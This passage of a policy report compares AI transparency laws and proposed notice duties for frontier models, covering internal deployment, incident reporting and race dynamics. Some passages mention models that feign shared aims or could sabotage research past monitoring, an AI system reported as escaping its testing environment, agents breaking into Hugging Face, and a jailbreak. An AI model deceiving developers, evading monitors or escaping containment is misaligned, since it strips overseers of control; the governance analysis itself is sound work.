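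The announcement itself does not trigger a notice requirement in any of the four jurisdictions. The company would have to provide the same documents on the same days if it cancelled the announcement but still gave the model to partners on day 93. In the American states, it would never have to publish a transparency report if it announced the model but kept it to itself.

Regulators learn from the announcement that the model exists, which helps the Commission use its power to request documents from providers. That power is hard to use without knowing what to ask for. California's office has no comparable power to demand test results, but the state's attorney general could investigate whether the announcement was misleading.

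### Three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined SB 53, RAISE, the EU rules and a federal bill, and identified three gaps in how these measures treat internal deployment.

The California and New York laws mention "extensive" internal use without defining it, so their scope is unclear. It might depend on how many people use the model, for how long, or how much the company relies on its work. In the example, the developer could say that the first two weeks of use, starting on day 44, were only a trial. The EU's treatment of internal models is also uncertain.

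Another is timing. Companies can keep changing an internal model because no customers depend on a stable version. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change looked important enough to report. The EU's Code handles this better than the state laws because it requires an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, such as through access to more tools. But the developer still judges what is material, and the Code requires those detailed reports only once a model is placed on the market.

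The last gap is in what regulators know. They can't tell whether their rules apply to a model until they know about it, which is hard when the model is used only inside the company. New York's register helps them identify companies, but this seems less useful than it sounds because the large developers are few and well known. Regulators lack a list of models, which the register will not provide.

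Illinois's law, which came after Kwon and Casper's review, narrows the information gap somewhat. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, and examines its internal controls, but does not have to test the models. An annual audit can also come too late, since a developer could train, use and replace a model between two audits.

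### Putting the laws into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the basic design of SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies know the most about their models, the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the results, while public bodies verify what they say.

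SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism in the law for checking whether a developer's summaries are accurate. The state does get some indirect help from employees who work on these risks, because they can report dangers or violations to the attorney general and the law protects them from retaliation. But this depends on an employee recognising a problem and being willing to risk their career to report it.

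Ziosi and colleagues say California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. They are more immediately concerned with the choices California makes now, such as which companies to cover, how much detail to require in frameworks and how to sort incoming incident reports. One of the writers has since joined the office that receives those reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

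The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws share much of their wording, but the states have different powers to fix its weaknesses. New York's office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could define "extensive" internal use or ask for notice when such use begins. California's Department of Technology must send the legislature recommended updates to the main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature would have to pass another law to adopt the updates.

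## What new notice duties have been proposed?

Under existing laws, regulators learn little about what an unreleased model can do or when a company starts using it. Researchers, companies and members of Congress have proposed ways to close these gaps. The proposals differ mainly in what would trigger a report: a test result, a change in how a company uses its models, an incident, or the size of the company. A few would also stop a model altogether.

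### When someone finds a dangerous capability

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a disclosure process for AI models in the United States, similar to the one used for software flaws. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker first and the public later, so that the maker can fix it before criminals find out. The paper calls the capabilities "dual-use" because a model that can attack computer networks, for example, can also help protect them. The process is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before anyone else learns of the capability or builds a model that has it.

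One of their examples is a developer that discovers, partway through training, that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. The process would then run as follows:

1. The developer reports the capability to a coordinator, a new government office that acts as a clearing house for such reports.
2. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency that leads on that kind of risk. For cyberattacks, this is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
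3. The agency checks the developer's test. If the result is alarming, it alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model and restricts its deployment.
4. Over the following months, government agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in infrastructure, so that operators can fix them.

In the example, a hostile state builds a similar model a year later and attacks American infrastructure with little effect.

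Outsiders may also find a capability. In another example, academic researchers testing a biological design tool before its release find that it could help someone get around the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. They tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. If it doesn't, the researchers can go to the coordinator through a whistleblower channel. A group of agencies led by the defence or health department then confirms the result in a laboratory, and suppliers work with researchers on better checks. They may have little time, since the example assumes that many more people could build a similar tool within 6 to 12 months.

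A report would list the developer's dangerous-capability tests and their results, the model's safeguards and the computing power used to train it. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which competitors would want to see. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to set a deadline and punish developers that fail to report, but they do not say how long the deadline should be. As precedents, they cite American rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack and give federal agencies one hour.

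The proposed coordinator would need an estimated 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That is cheap, but the office would mostly pass on information. Anthropic went through a similar process with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, without a coordinator and with partners it chose itself. Maintainers were slow to repair the reported flaws. Early notice helps only if somebody has the time and money to act on it, and the repairs may cost far more than the notice.

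Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Given a vague definition, some developers would report everything to avoid liability, while others might withhold reports for fear that the law's protections wouldn't cover them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest borrowing a scheme from computer security that sorts flaws by the response they need, from monitoring to immediate action. Officials would still have to agree on what the labels mean. One official might call a capability "high" risk if it could be expected to kill 10 people, and another only if the expected toll were 1,000.

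In 2024 the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo also called for developers to disclose capabilities still in development. Immediate public disclosure would let more people scrutinise these capabilities, but defenders would lose their head start over attackers. A law could require developers to report confidentially first and publish later, as Anthropic promised to do with the flaws that Mythos Preview found.

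Any duty triggered by a finding also gives developers a reason not to investigate. Ball himself later made a version of this objection. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that if a law applied only to developers whose models had dangerous properties, developers would avoid investigating those properties. The incentive is weaker if the law already covers the developer and a finding only requires one more report, but a developer that never tested for a capability would still have nothing to report.

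### When a company uses a model internally

A duty tied to internal use is harder to avoid in this way, because a company that doesn't use its best model gives up much of the benefit of having it. The laws in California, New York and the EU already address internal use to some extent, but they leave developers a lot of freedom over what to report. Delaney and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote a voluntary standard to fill that gap.

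Under the standard, a company first asks whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released. The system may be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes its intentions harder to check, for example by letting it reason in numbers instead of words. If the system is riskier, the company should write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that using the system is acceptably safe.

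The safety case has to address the means, motive and opportunity of both a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee with bad intentions. A developer might argue that its model lacks the skill to sabotage research unnoticed, has shown no inclination to do so and could not get past the company's monitoring. The argument about skill will weaken as models improve. Inclination is hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims. The argument about monitoring is most convincing if the company regularly tries to defeat its own controls.

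Under one proposal, a company would send the regulator an update within 14 days if a new model or a serious incident undermined its safety case. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, so an update would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. Under California's quarterly schedule, the state might have received nothing by then.

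The company would describe its defences against disloyal staff in a confidential annex, since the details could help someone get around them. It would also have to present the best arguments against its own conclusions. But the standard gives regulators no power to stop a model if they find the safety case weak, and a company could have used the model heavily for two weeks before the report arrived.

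Charnock and colleagues focus on what the reports should contain. They would have developers report whenever they significantly change how they use internal models, and at least every 90 days. The contents fall into four categories, and disclosing each carries some risk for the developer:

| Category | Examples | Risks of disclosure | Ways to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; differences from public models; share of internal computing | Reveals research strategy; may push rivals to speed up; frequent testing is a burden | Tell regulators first and the public later; publish rough figures |
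| Usage | Tasks; how long the model works without human direction | Reveals how the company works; high autonomy may attract scrutiny | Publish broad descriptions only |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; tests for misaligned behaviour | Exposes weaknesses to attackers | Publish how the company trains the model to behave; keep details of monitoring confidential |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; plans for responding to worrying behaviour | May discourage companies from examining themselves closely; may let them excuse weak rules by pointing to weaker rivals | Agree to keep outside reviews confidential |

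Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers start with four disclosures that bring large benefits with little burden. These are the worrying behaviours they watch for and how they would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they use, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This last figure seems especially useful to a regulator. If it fell from 90% in January to 30% in June, the regulator would know that people were losing track of the process, without needing to understand any of the changes.

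They also want developers to report new kinds of sensitive use even when the existing safety case covers them. For example, a company would have to report the first time it let a model generate its successor's training data, even if it thought the risk had not increased. They acknowledge that such changes may be frequent, which could lead companies to rush their reports, and that outsiders would struggle to check what the reports say. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, partly because the reports leave a written record. This is less reassuring when the record is confidential and nobody outside the company can test the model.

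### When something goes wrong

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a safety case arguing that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, such as by helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if the model has harmed nobody. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a programmer without security training to exploit flaws in realistic conditions. If a researcher then showed that it can, the developer would have an incident to report.

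The regime has three phases. The first is writing the national security case. In the second, the developer reports an incident to a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it, and the agency coordinates emergency measures if needed. In the third, the agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and some access to its inner workings. It can then order security improvements at every relevant company, including those that had no incident.

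Ortega bases this design on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms, fields where a single accident could kill hundreds of people or more. Regulators in these fields clearly define what counts as an incident and collect reports of near misses. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and the Federal Aviation Administration can then change the rules for everyone.

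The comparison with airlines is weaker on how to define an incident. An airline cannot decide what counts as an engine failure, but an AI developer would write the claims that determine what counts as an incident, so it could reduce what it has to report by claiming less. The agency would therefore need the power to reject a national security case that claimed too little.

Ortega designed the regime for models that are already public, but notes that developers could also write national security cases for internal models. The proposal would then resemble the standard by Delaney and colleagues, since both would require a report when new evidence undermines a safety case. The two deadlines could work together, because a day is long enough to tell an agency that something has happened, and two weeks is more realistic for a revised safety case.

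A bill in Congress defines an incident more narrowly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Erin Houchin mentioned an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

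The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as the state laws. Under the state laws, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. The bill drops that condition, so three of its four categories require no harm, although a model's deception of its developer must still show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify if "loss of control" includes a model leaving its test environment, but lawyers could dispute that reading.

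The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would have to give the date, explain why the event qualified and say whether it involved internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Under Secretary would also write the detailed rules and license private organisations to verify developers' safety measures. The bill appears to give the Under Secretary no power to subpoena records, so an investigation would depend heavily on what the developer volunteered.

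The duty to report incidents would apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Under Secretary could raise this threshold but not lower it, so the law could not be adjusted for more efficient algorithms.

In early September, LegiScan listed the *FRONTIER Act* as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Another House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would also require certain developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

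### When a company is large enough

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate frontier AI companies instead of trying to define a dangerous model. Their illustrative wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

Some argue that computation thresholds are becoming unreliable. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Models of this kind improve their answers by using more computation to answer each question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether computation counts twice when a training run fails and restarts, and whether to count computation used to produce artificial training data.

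A regulator could check a spending threshold against a company's accounts. The threshold would also cover a company that spends heavily but sells nothing, which the states' revenue threshold does not. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that banking and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat linked companies as one. A bigger problem is that someone might build a dangerous model for much less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models far behind the frontier.

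A regulator learns nothing about a company's latest model from the company's size, so much depends on what duties covered companies have. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of options without endorsing any. A company might have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests it had run to look for them. Between these disclosures, it might also have to report major decisions likely to increase capabilities substantially or create a serious risk. At the strict end, the government could license and continuously inspect AI companies, as it does nuclear power plants.

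A duty to report on testing partly solves the problem of developers choosing not to test for dangerous capabilities. A company that had not tested for one would have to say so at the next deadline, whereas a duty triggered by a finding would not require it to report anything.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that the government might place its own auditors in each frontier company. An evaluator inside the company could notice a new capability directly, without waiting for a report. But evaluators admitted under a voluntary promise can lose their access, and they would be of little help to regulators unless they were free to share their findings.

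### Proposals to stop a model

Most of these proposals would inform the government of a danger without giving it new powers to halt a model. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. An order could cover internal use as well. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

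Policy Gradients reports that the bill would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, as well as parts of existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have one set of rules to follow, but states would have less room to go further if those rules proved too weak.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let a court halt a model, but only if the foreseeable harm exceeded stated levels. That threshold would protect developers from officials who acted on a vague fear or for political reasons. It would also require someone to predict the harm well enough to convince a judge, possibly before anyone outside the company had used the model.

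A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further still, by banning systems with certain capabilities whether or not anyone deploys them. This would give developers a much stronger incentive not to look for those capabilities, because confirming one would also confirm that they had broken the law. As Ball and Ramakrishnan note, a model's capabilities are hardest to determine during training, so a developer might not know that its model had a banned capability until afterwards.

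OpenAI's federal blueprint includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably restrict what the government could buy. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that these requirements rely on methods that do not exist yet. It argues that the blueprint's list of duties is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. The objection matters even more for a ban or a court order, because a regulator who receives an uncertain test result can ask for another test, but a judge has to decide whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

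### Public claims and threats

None of the six most detailed notice proposals would require a report simply because a developer had made a public claim or someone had threatened to shut down a model. A claim could still matter indirectly because of what it reveals about the model or the company. Under Ortega's proposal, a company would have an incident to report if it announced that its model could do something its national security case had ruled out. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's, a company that announced plans to spend $1 billion would give regulators evidence that the law covered it.

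| Proposal | Trigger | Who is told | Deadline | Is a public claim a trigger? | Is a threat a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Someone finds a dangerous capability | Government coordinator | Not specified | No | No |
| Delaney and colleagues | Riskier internal system, or evidence that undermines its safety case | Regulators; summary for the public | 14 days; otherwise every three months | No | No |
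| Charnock and colleagues | Significant change in internal use | Regulators or trusted third parties; summary for the public | At the change, and at least every 90 days | No | No |
| Ortega | Event that weakens a claim in the national security case | Government agency | 24 hours | Only if it weakens the case | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours | No | No |
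| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Company's spending on AI development | Government, the public or another suitable party | Regular intervals, and at major decisions | No, but it may be evidence of planned spending | No |

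## Should a capability claim or demonstration trigger duties by itself?

A developer could avoid a duty triggered by capability claims by saying nothing. The rule itself would be easy to write, within the limits of free-speech law. In a few lines, it could require any developer that publicly claimed a dangerous capability for an unreleased model, or demonstrated one, to send its test results to an authority within, say, five days. Officials could spot most cases by reading the news.

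### Why a claim might deserve a duty

The simplest argument for the rule is that regulators often first learn of an unreleased model from its announcement, and a right to see the evidence at that point would let them check the claims. With GPT-6 Astra, they would have had 27 days to do so before release. Opponents can answer that the announcement already gives notice and that officials can ask the company for more information, but California's office has no power to demand test results, so the company could refuse. A better objection is that claims often come late. With Claude Mythos Preview, a duty that began with the announcement would have missed six weeks of internal use.

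A claim can also change what other people do before anyone outside the company has used the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, describe Cold War precedents. President Eisenhower knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme, but he underestimated its progress and did not hurry the American one. He changed his mind after the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit about four months later.

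A false claim can have a similar effect to a genuine demonstration like Sputnik. The month Sputnik was launched, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, falsely declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force's own estimates seemed to support him, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviets might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing the truth. But misinformation probably explains only part of the buildup, since the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, well after it knew the real numbers. Still, the bluff made a bad estimate more believable, and a duty to produce evidence would be most useful in cases like this.

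Making a claim can give the developer leverage, too. Suppose a company announces that its unreleased model can break into most banks' payment systems. It has threatened nobody, but every bank now wants early access, and the company decides who gets it and on what terms. The claim may also impress investors. *The Munition in Every Press Release*, a pseudonymous and openly speculative essay about Anthropic, points out that "too dangerous to release" also sounds like "far ahead of the competition" to potential investors. Opponents would call this ordinary marketing, which laws against fraud and misleading advertising already cover. But those laws deal with false claims, and the banks have a bigger problem if the claim is true.

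### Exaggeration and silence

Developers have reasons to exaggerate, so officials might spend weeks examining models that turn out to be ordinary. Supporters of the rule can reply that they want to see the evidence because developers exaggerate. A developer that had overstated its results could end the matter quickly by handing over the real ones, and the embarrassment might make it more careful in its next announcement. This reply is convincing if the duty is only to produce evidence, but not if the developer must stop using the model, because a careless marketing claim could then halt harmless research.

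The concern that developers might stay silent is harder to answer, because a duty triggered by announcing a capability discourages the announcement. In a hypothetical example, if announcing a dangerous capability is worth 10 to a developer because it attracts customers and investors, and complying with the duty costs 15, the developer loses 5 by announcing it.

| What the developer does | Result if the duty attaches to the announcement | Result if the duty attaches to the measured capability |
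|---|---|---|
| Announces the capability and complies | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Stays silent but hides nothing from the authority | 0 | −15 |
| Stays silent and hides the capability | 0 | Minus the expected penalty |

If the announcement triggers the duty, a developer that would gain 10 from announcing and spend 15 on compliance stays silent, because speaking would leave it 5 worse off. The public then learns nothing and the authority receives no report. If the measured capability triggers the duty instead, the developer bears the cost of 15 whether or not it speaks, so it has a reason to make the announcement and recover 10.

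The developer could still try to hide the capability, perhaps by leaving a test result out of its records. It would then face an expected penalty equal to the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Hiding can benefit the developer only if the expected penalty is below the 15 it saves. For a developer that wanted publicity, the expected penalty would have to be below 5, because hiding also means giving up an announcement worth 10. If the penalty is 40 and the chance of getting caught is 25%, the expected penalty is 10. A developer that prefers secrecy anyway will then hide the capability, while one that wants to announce it will comply.

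A capability-based duty therefore needs either good detection or large penalties. If the chance of getting caught were 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 150 to deter the secretive developer. If the units are millions of dollars, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter a single act of concealment even if the state caught every offender. An EU fine of €600 million would be enough even with a 10% chance of detection. The law would also have to require testing, as with any duty triggered by a finding.

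Companies' own safety policies already set capability thresholds that trigger duties. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) is a primer on such commitments, which a company can't escape by keeping quiet about its model.

Supporters of a claim-based duty can answer the silence objection well by keeping the duty light. If sending in existing test results is a burden of 2 instead of 15, a developer that announces still comes out 8 ahead, so it will speak. The objection is strong against bans and expensive audits, and much weaker against a short confidential notice. It still has some force there, because a developer that expects no benefit from speaking, and would do so only to warn people, may stay silent even if the burden is only 2.

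### Telling a boast from a warning

A company that says "Our model can break into most hospital networks" could be boasting or warning, and it looks impressive either way. An official who reads the claim would want to know whether it is true and what the company plans to do about it.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that would bring the sender political, reputational or financial losses if it went back on them. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care* explains the reasoning. Weak actors want to pass for strong ones, so the audience learns very little from a statement that requires little sacrifice. It learns more from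 one that requires a large sacrifice, because only actors who care enough will make that sacrifice.

CSET describes four ways to make a signal costly:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as when a company pays for large testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due later and keep coming. A company might agree to continuing checks on how it uses the chips in its data centres.
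- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can recover some of the money over time. Investing in models whose workings are easier to interpret is one example.

The study treats Anthropic's decision to hold a model back from early release as an example of instalment costs, because the company gave up revenue it might have earned.

By this standard, a bare capability claim is a weak signal because making one takes only a blog post, and a claim as cautious as OpenAI's first statement about Astra leaves the company almost nothing to retract. Withholding a model is a stronger signal because the company loses sales. But a company might also withhold a model because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone or expects scarcity to raise the price. CSET itself warns that officials may misread signals without the context to judge a capability, and that companies may think about the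 costs differently from governments.

A claim-based duty would deter empty boasts, but it would also deter selfless warnings, which a regulator needs most. Suppose that announcing a capability is worth 20 to a developer whose model has it, because customers try the model and stay, and 10 to a bluffer, whose customers leave. A duty that costs 15 would silence the bluffer and leave the honest developer with a gain of 5, so officials could take every remaining claim seriously. But it would also silence a developer that wanted to warn the public about its own model and expected to gain nothing from doing so.

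### Showing that a model is benign

Developers also make reassuring claims, which are harder to check. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, written before the 2024 US election, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that developers urgently need ways to prove that they are not a significant danger to anyone else. By this he means that outsiders should be highly confident that a developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help somebody else cause one, or let thieves steal the means to cause one. They should also be highly confident that the developer's statements about its models' risks and uses are complete and accurate, that it isn't planning to harm anyone, and that there would be visible signs well in advance if that changed.

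A capability claim is much easier to prove than a claim that a model's owner will never use it to attack. One successful attack on a test network shows that the model can attack, but no number of demonstrations can rule out a future attack by its owner. A general-purpose model has both harmless and harmful uses, and the evidence that would settle the question might expose trade secrets, private data or security measures. Brundage thinks trying to verify such claims is worthwhile because companies and armies that can't tell whether their rivals are being careful will cut corners to keep up. He points out that nuclear powers learned to inspect each other's weapons facilities, and that inspectors regularly visit chemical factories without giving away the owners' secrets.

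He suggests using neutral auditors, who could confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence, and rewarding people anywhere in the world who expose a false one. The American financial regulator already pays whistleblowers such rewards. He also notes that if the law requires companies to disclose certain information, none of them has to take the commercial risk of sharing it alone. That is an argument for imposing the duty on every developer with a similar model, not only on those that make claims.

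A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Finding ways to credibly signal the benignness of AI development and deployment* suggested that tests for dangerous capabilities could be enough for now, as long as outsiders knew that they were testing the company's best model and that the company had no secret projects. This works until the tests find a dangerous capability. The developer then has to show that the dangerous model is in safe hands, which the reader calls an open problem. OpenAI's confirmation that Astra had reached the Critical level suggests that tests are no longer enough, at least for hacking.

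A claim-based duty could help slightly with this problem. If the authority announced that it had found the developer's evidence sound, the developer would gain some credibility. Some developers might then welcome the duty, especially those whose warnings the public had dismissed as publicity.

### Is it safer if rivals know more?

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race in which better information often does not make everyone safer. People who want more disclosure usually assume that it does.

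In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works properly.

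A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so skill matters more when µ is larger. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which makes little difference if µ is 10 and a great deal if µ is 1.

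When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and both know this. The weaker team could drop all its precautions and score 1.2. To match that, the stronger team can have a safety level of at most 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.5, the stronger team could take every precaution without falling behind.

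It is different when each team knows only its own capability. A weak team takes risks because it expects to be behind, while a strong one can relax, so a disaster is likely only if every team happens to be weak. If teams don't even know their own capabilities, they all choose the same level of safety, and none can tell whether it is in a position where cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues give a formula for the overall chance of disaster in each situation. For two teams, the formulas produce these results:

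| What the teams know | Chance of disaster if µ = 2 and *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own. Real developers know a good deal about their own models, so it is more useful to compare private with public knowledge. Making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first set of numbers, but lowers it from 56% to 42% in the second, where the teams are less hostile and cutting corners makes more difference. The well-known warning that information makes races more dangerous is therefore only partly true, even in the model it comes from.

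Emery-Xu and colleagues changed one important assumption. In the earlier model the best score always wins, but research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may get there first. They therefore had two states compete in a race where a lead only improves the odds. If *k* is a state's score, its chance of winning is

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how "decisive" the race is. When *m* is 1, a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time, which is little better than tossing a coin. When *m* is 6, it wins 77% of the time. As *m* increases without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the earlier model's results return.

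In this version, learning about a rival has two opposite effects. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, while closely matched ones neglect safety to win. Which effect is larger depends on *m*, which is higher when luck matters less in the race. In simulations with a high enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was riskier than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, disclosure made the race safer. When luck matters more, closely matched states have less to gain from neglecting safety, so knowing that they are close does less harm. But a state that has to guess about its rival may still gamble because it fears that it is losing.

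Nobody has measured *m* for frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low for new technologies and high for technologies that improve on established ones or are nearly finished. Their example is the atomic bomb. American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing important results on nuclear fission while success looked doubtful, and stopped as a bomb came within reach. Developers have improved AI models fairly predictably by using more computing power, which suggests a high *m*, but DeepSeek's success with far less computing power suggests a lower *m*.

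Both models also assume that teams can't choose whether to reveal their capabilities, and that what teams learn about each other is always true. Real developers may exaggerate, and they choose what to announce, which is the choice a claim-based duty is meant to influence. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the teams can't choose whether to reveal their capabilities, and warn that believing unfounded hype about rapid progress could lead states to take needless risks.

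The models also leave out some of the harms of secrecy. South Africa built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without starting a race, but only because other governments didn't realise how far it had got. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks.

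When a public claim triggers a duty to provide evidence, rivals have already heard the claim, so the duty's effect on them depends on who receives the evidence. Rivals learn nothing more if the developer gives it confidentially to an authority. Publishing it would expose an exaggerated claim, which could reassure rivals, but proof of a true claim may alarm a competitor that is close behind.

### Did Anthropic's warnings invite government action?

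In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Several commentators thought Anthropic had partly brought this on itself by talking so much about danger. The technology site Spyglass told the company to be careful what it wished for, since it had been the loudest advocate of stricter controls. The journalist Mathew Ingram jokingly compared it to a boy who cried wolf until the townsfolk set up a department to detect wolves. Lambert (2026, *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*) suspected that this kind of government intervention would have come 6 to 12 months later if the company had not compared AI to nuclear weapons.

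*The Munition in Every Press Release* makes the argument most fully. Anthropic had published thresholds at which its models would need extra protection. It then told the public that the Mythos models were capable enough to need restricting, and restricted them before any official ordered it to. The company meant to build trust, but an official looking for grounds to act could treat every statement as an admission. The writer compares Anthropic with the American software companies of the 1990s that advertised strong encryption while their government classed it as a munition. Some of them sold deliberately weakened products abroad for years.

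There is little evidence that the warnings caused the order, as the essay's writer concedes. The government had not published its letter, and Anthropic said the letter referred to a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and not to the company's marketing. The jailbreak report was also new, whereas Anthropic had long been giving similar warnings. Lambert thinks there was a real but narrow security problem, and that hostility towards Anthropic influenced the decision. OpenAI, whose warnings were less loud, also came under pressure and staggered the release of GPT-5.6 that year because of a government request.

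The best evidence for the theory comes from David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI. In a post reproduced on the blog page *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026), he complained that playing down the jailbreak was not "consistent with Anthropic's brand as the AI safety company". His remark shows a particularly awkward form of Brundage's problem, in which a company's past warnings can make its later reassurances harder to believe. He wasn't stating the legal basis for the order, however.

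Critics of the order worried instead that if governments punish companies for warning them, the companies will stop. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the government singled out Anthropic after the company had put unusually strict limits on its model at its own expense and drawn attention to the model's hacking skills. A competitor with an equally capable model might reasonably decide to say less about it. The munition essay suggested watching for this in the following months.

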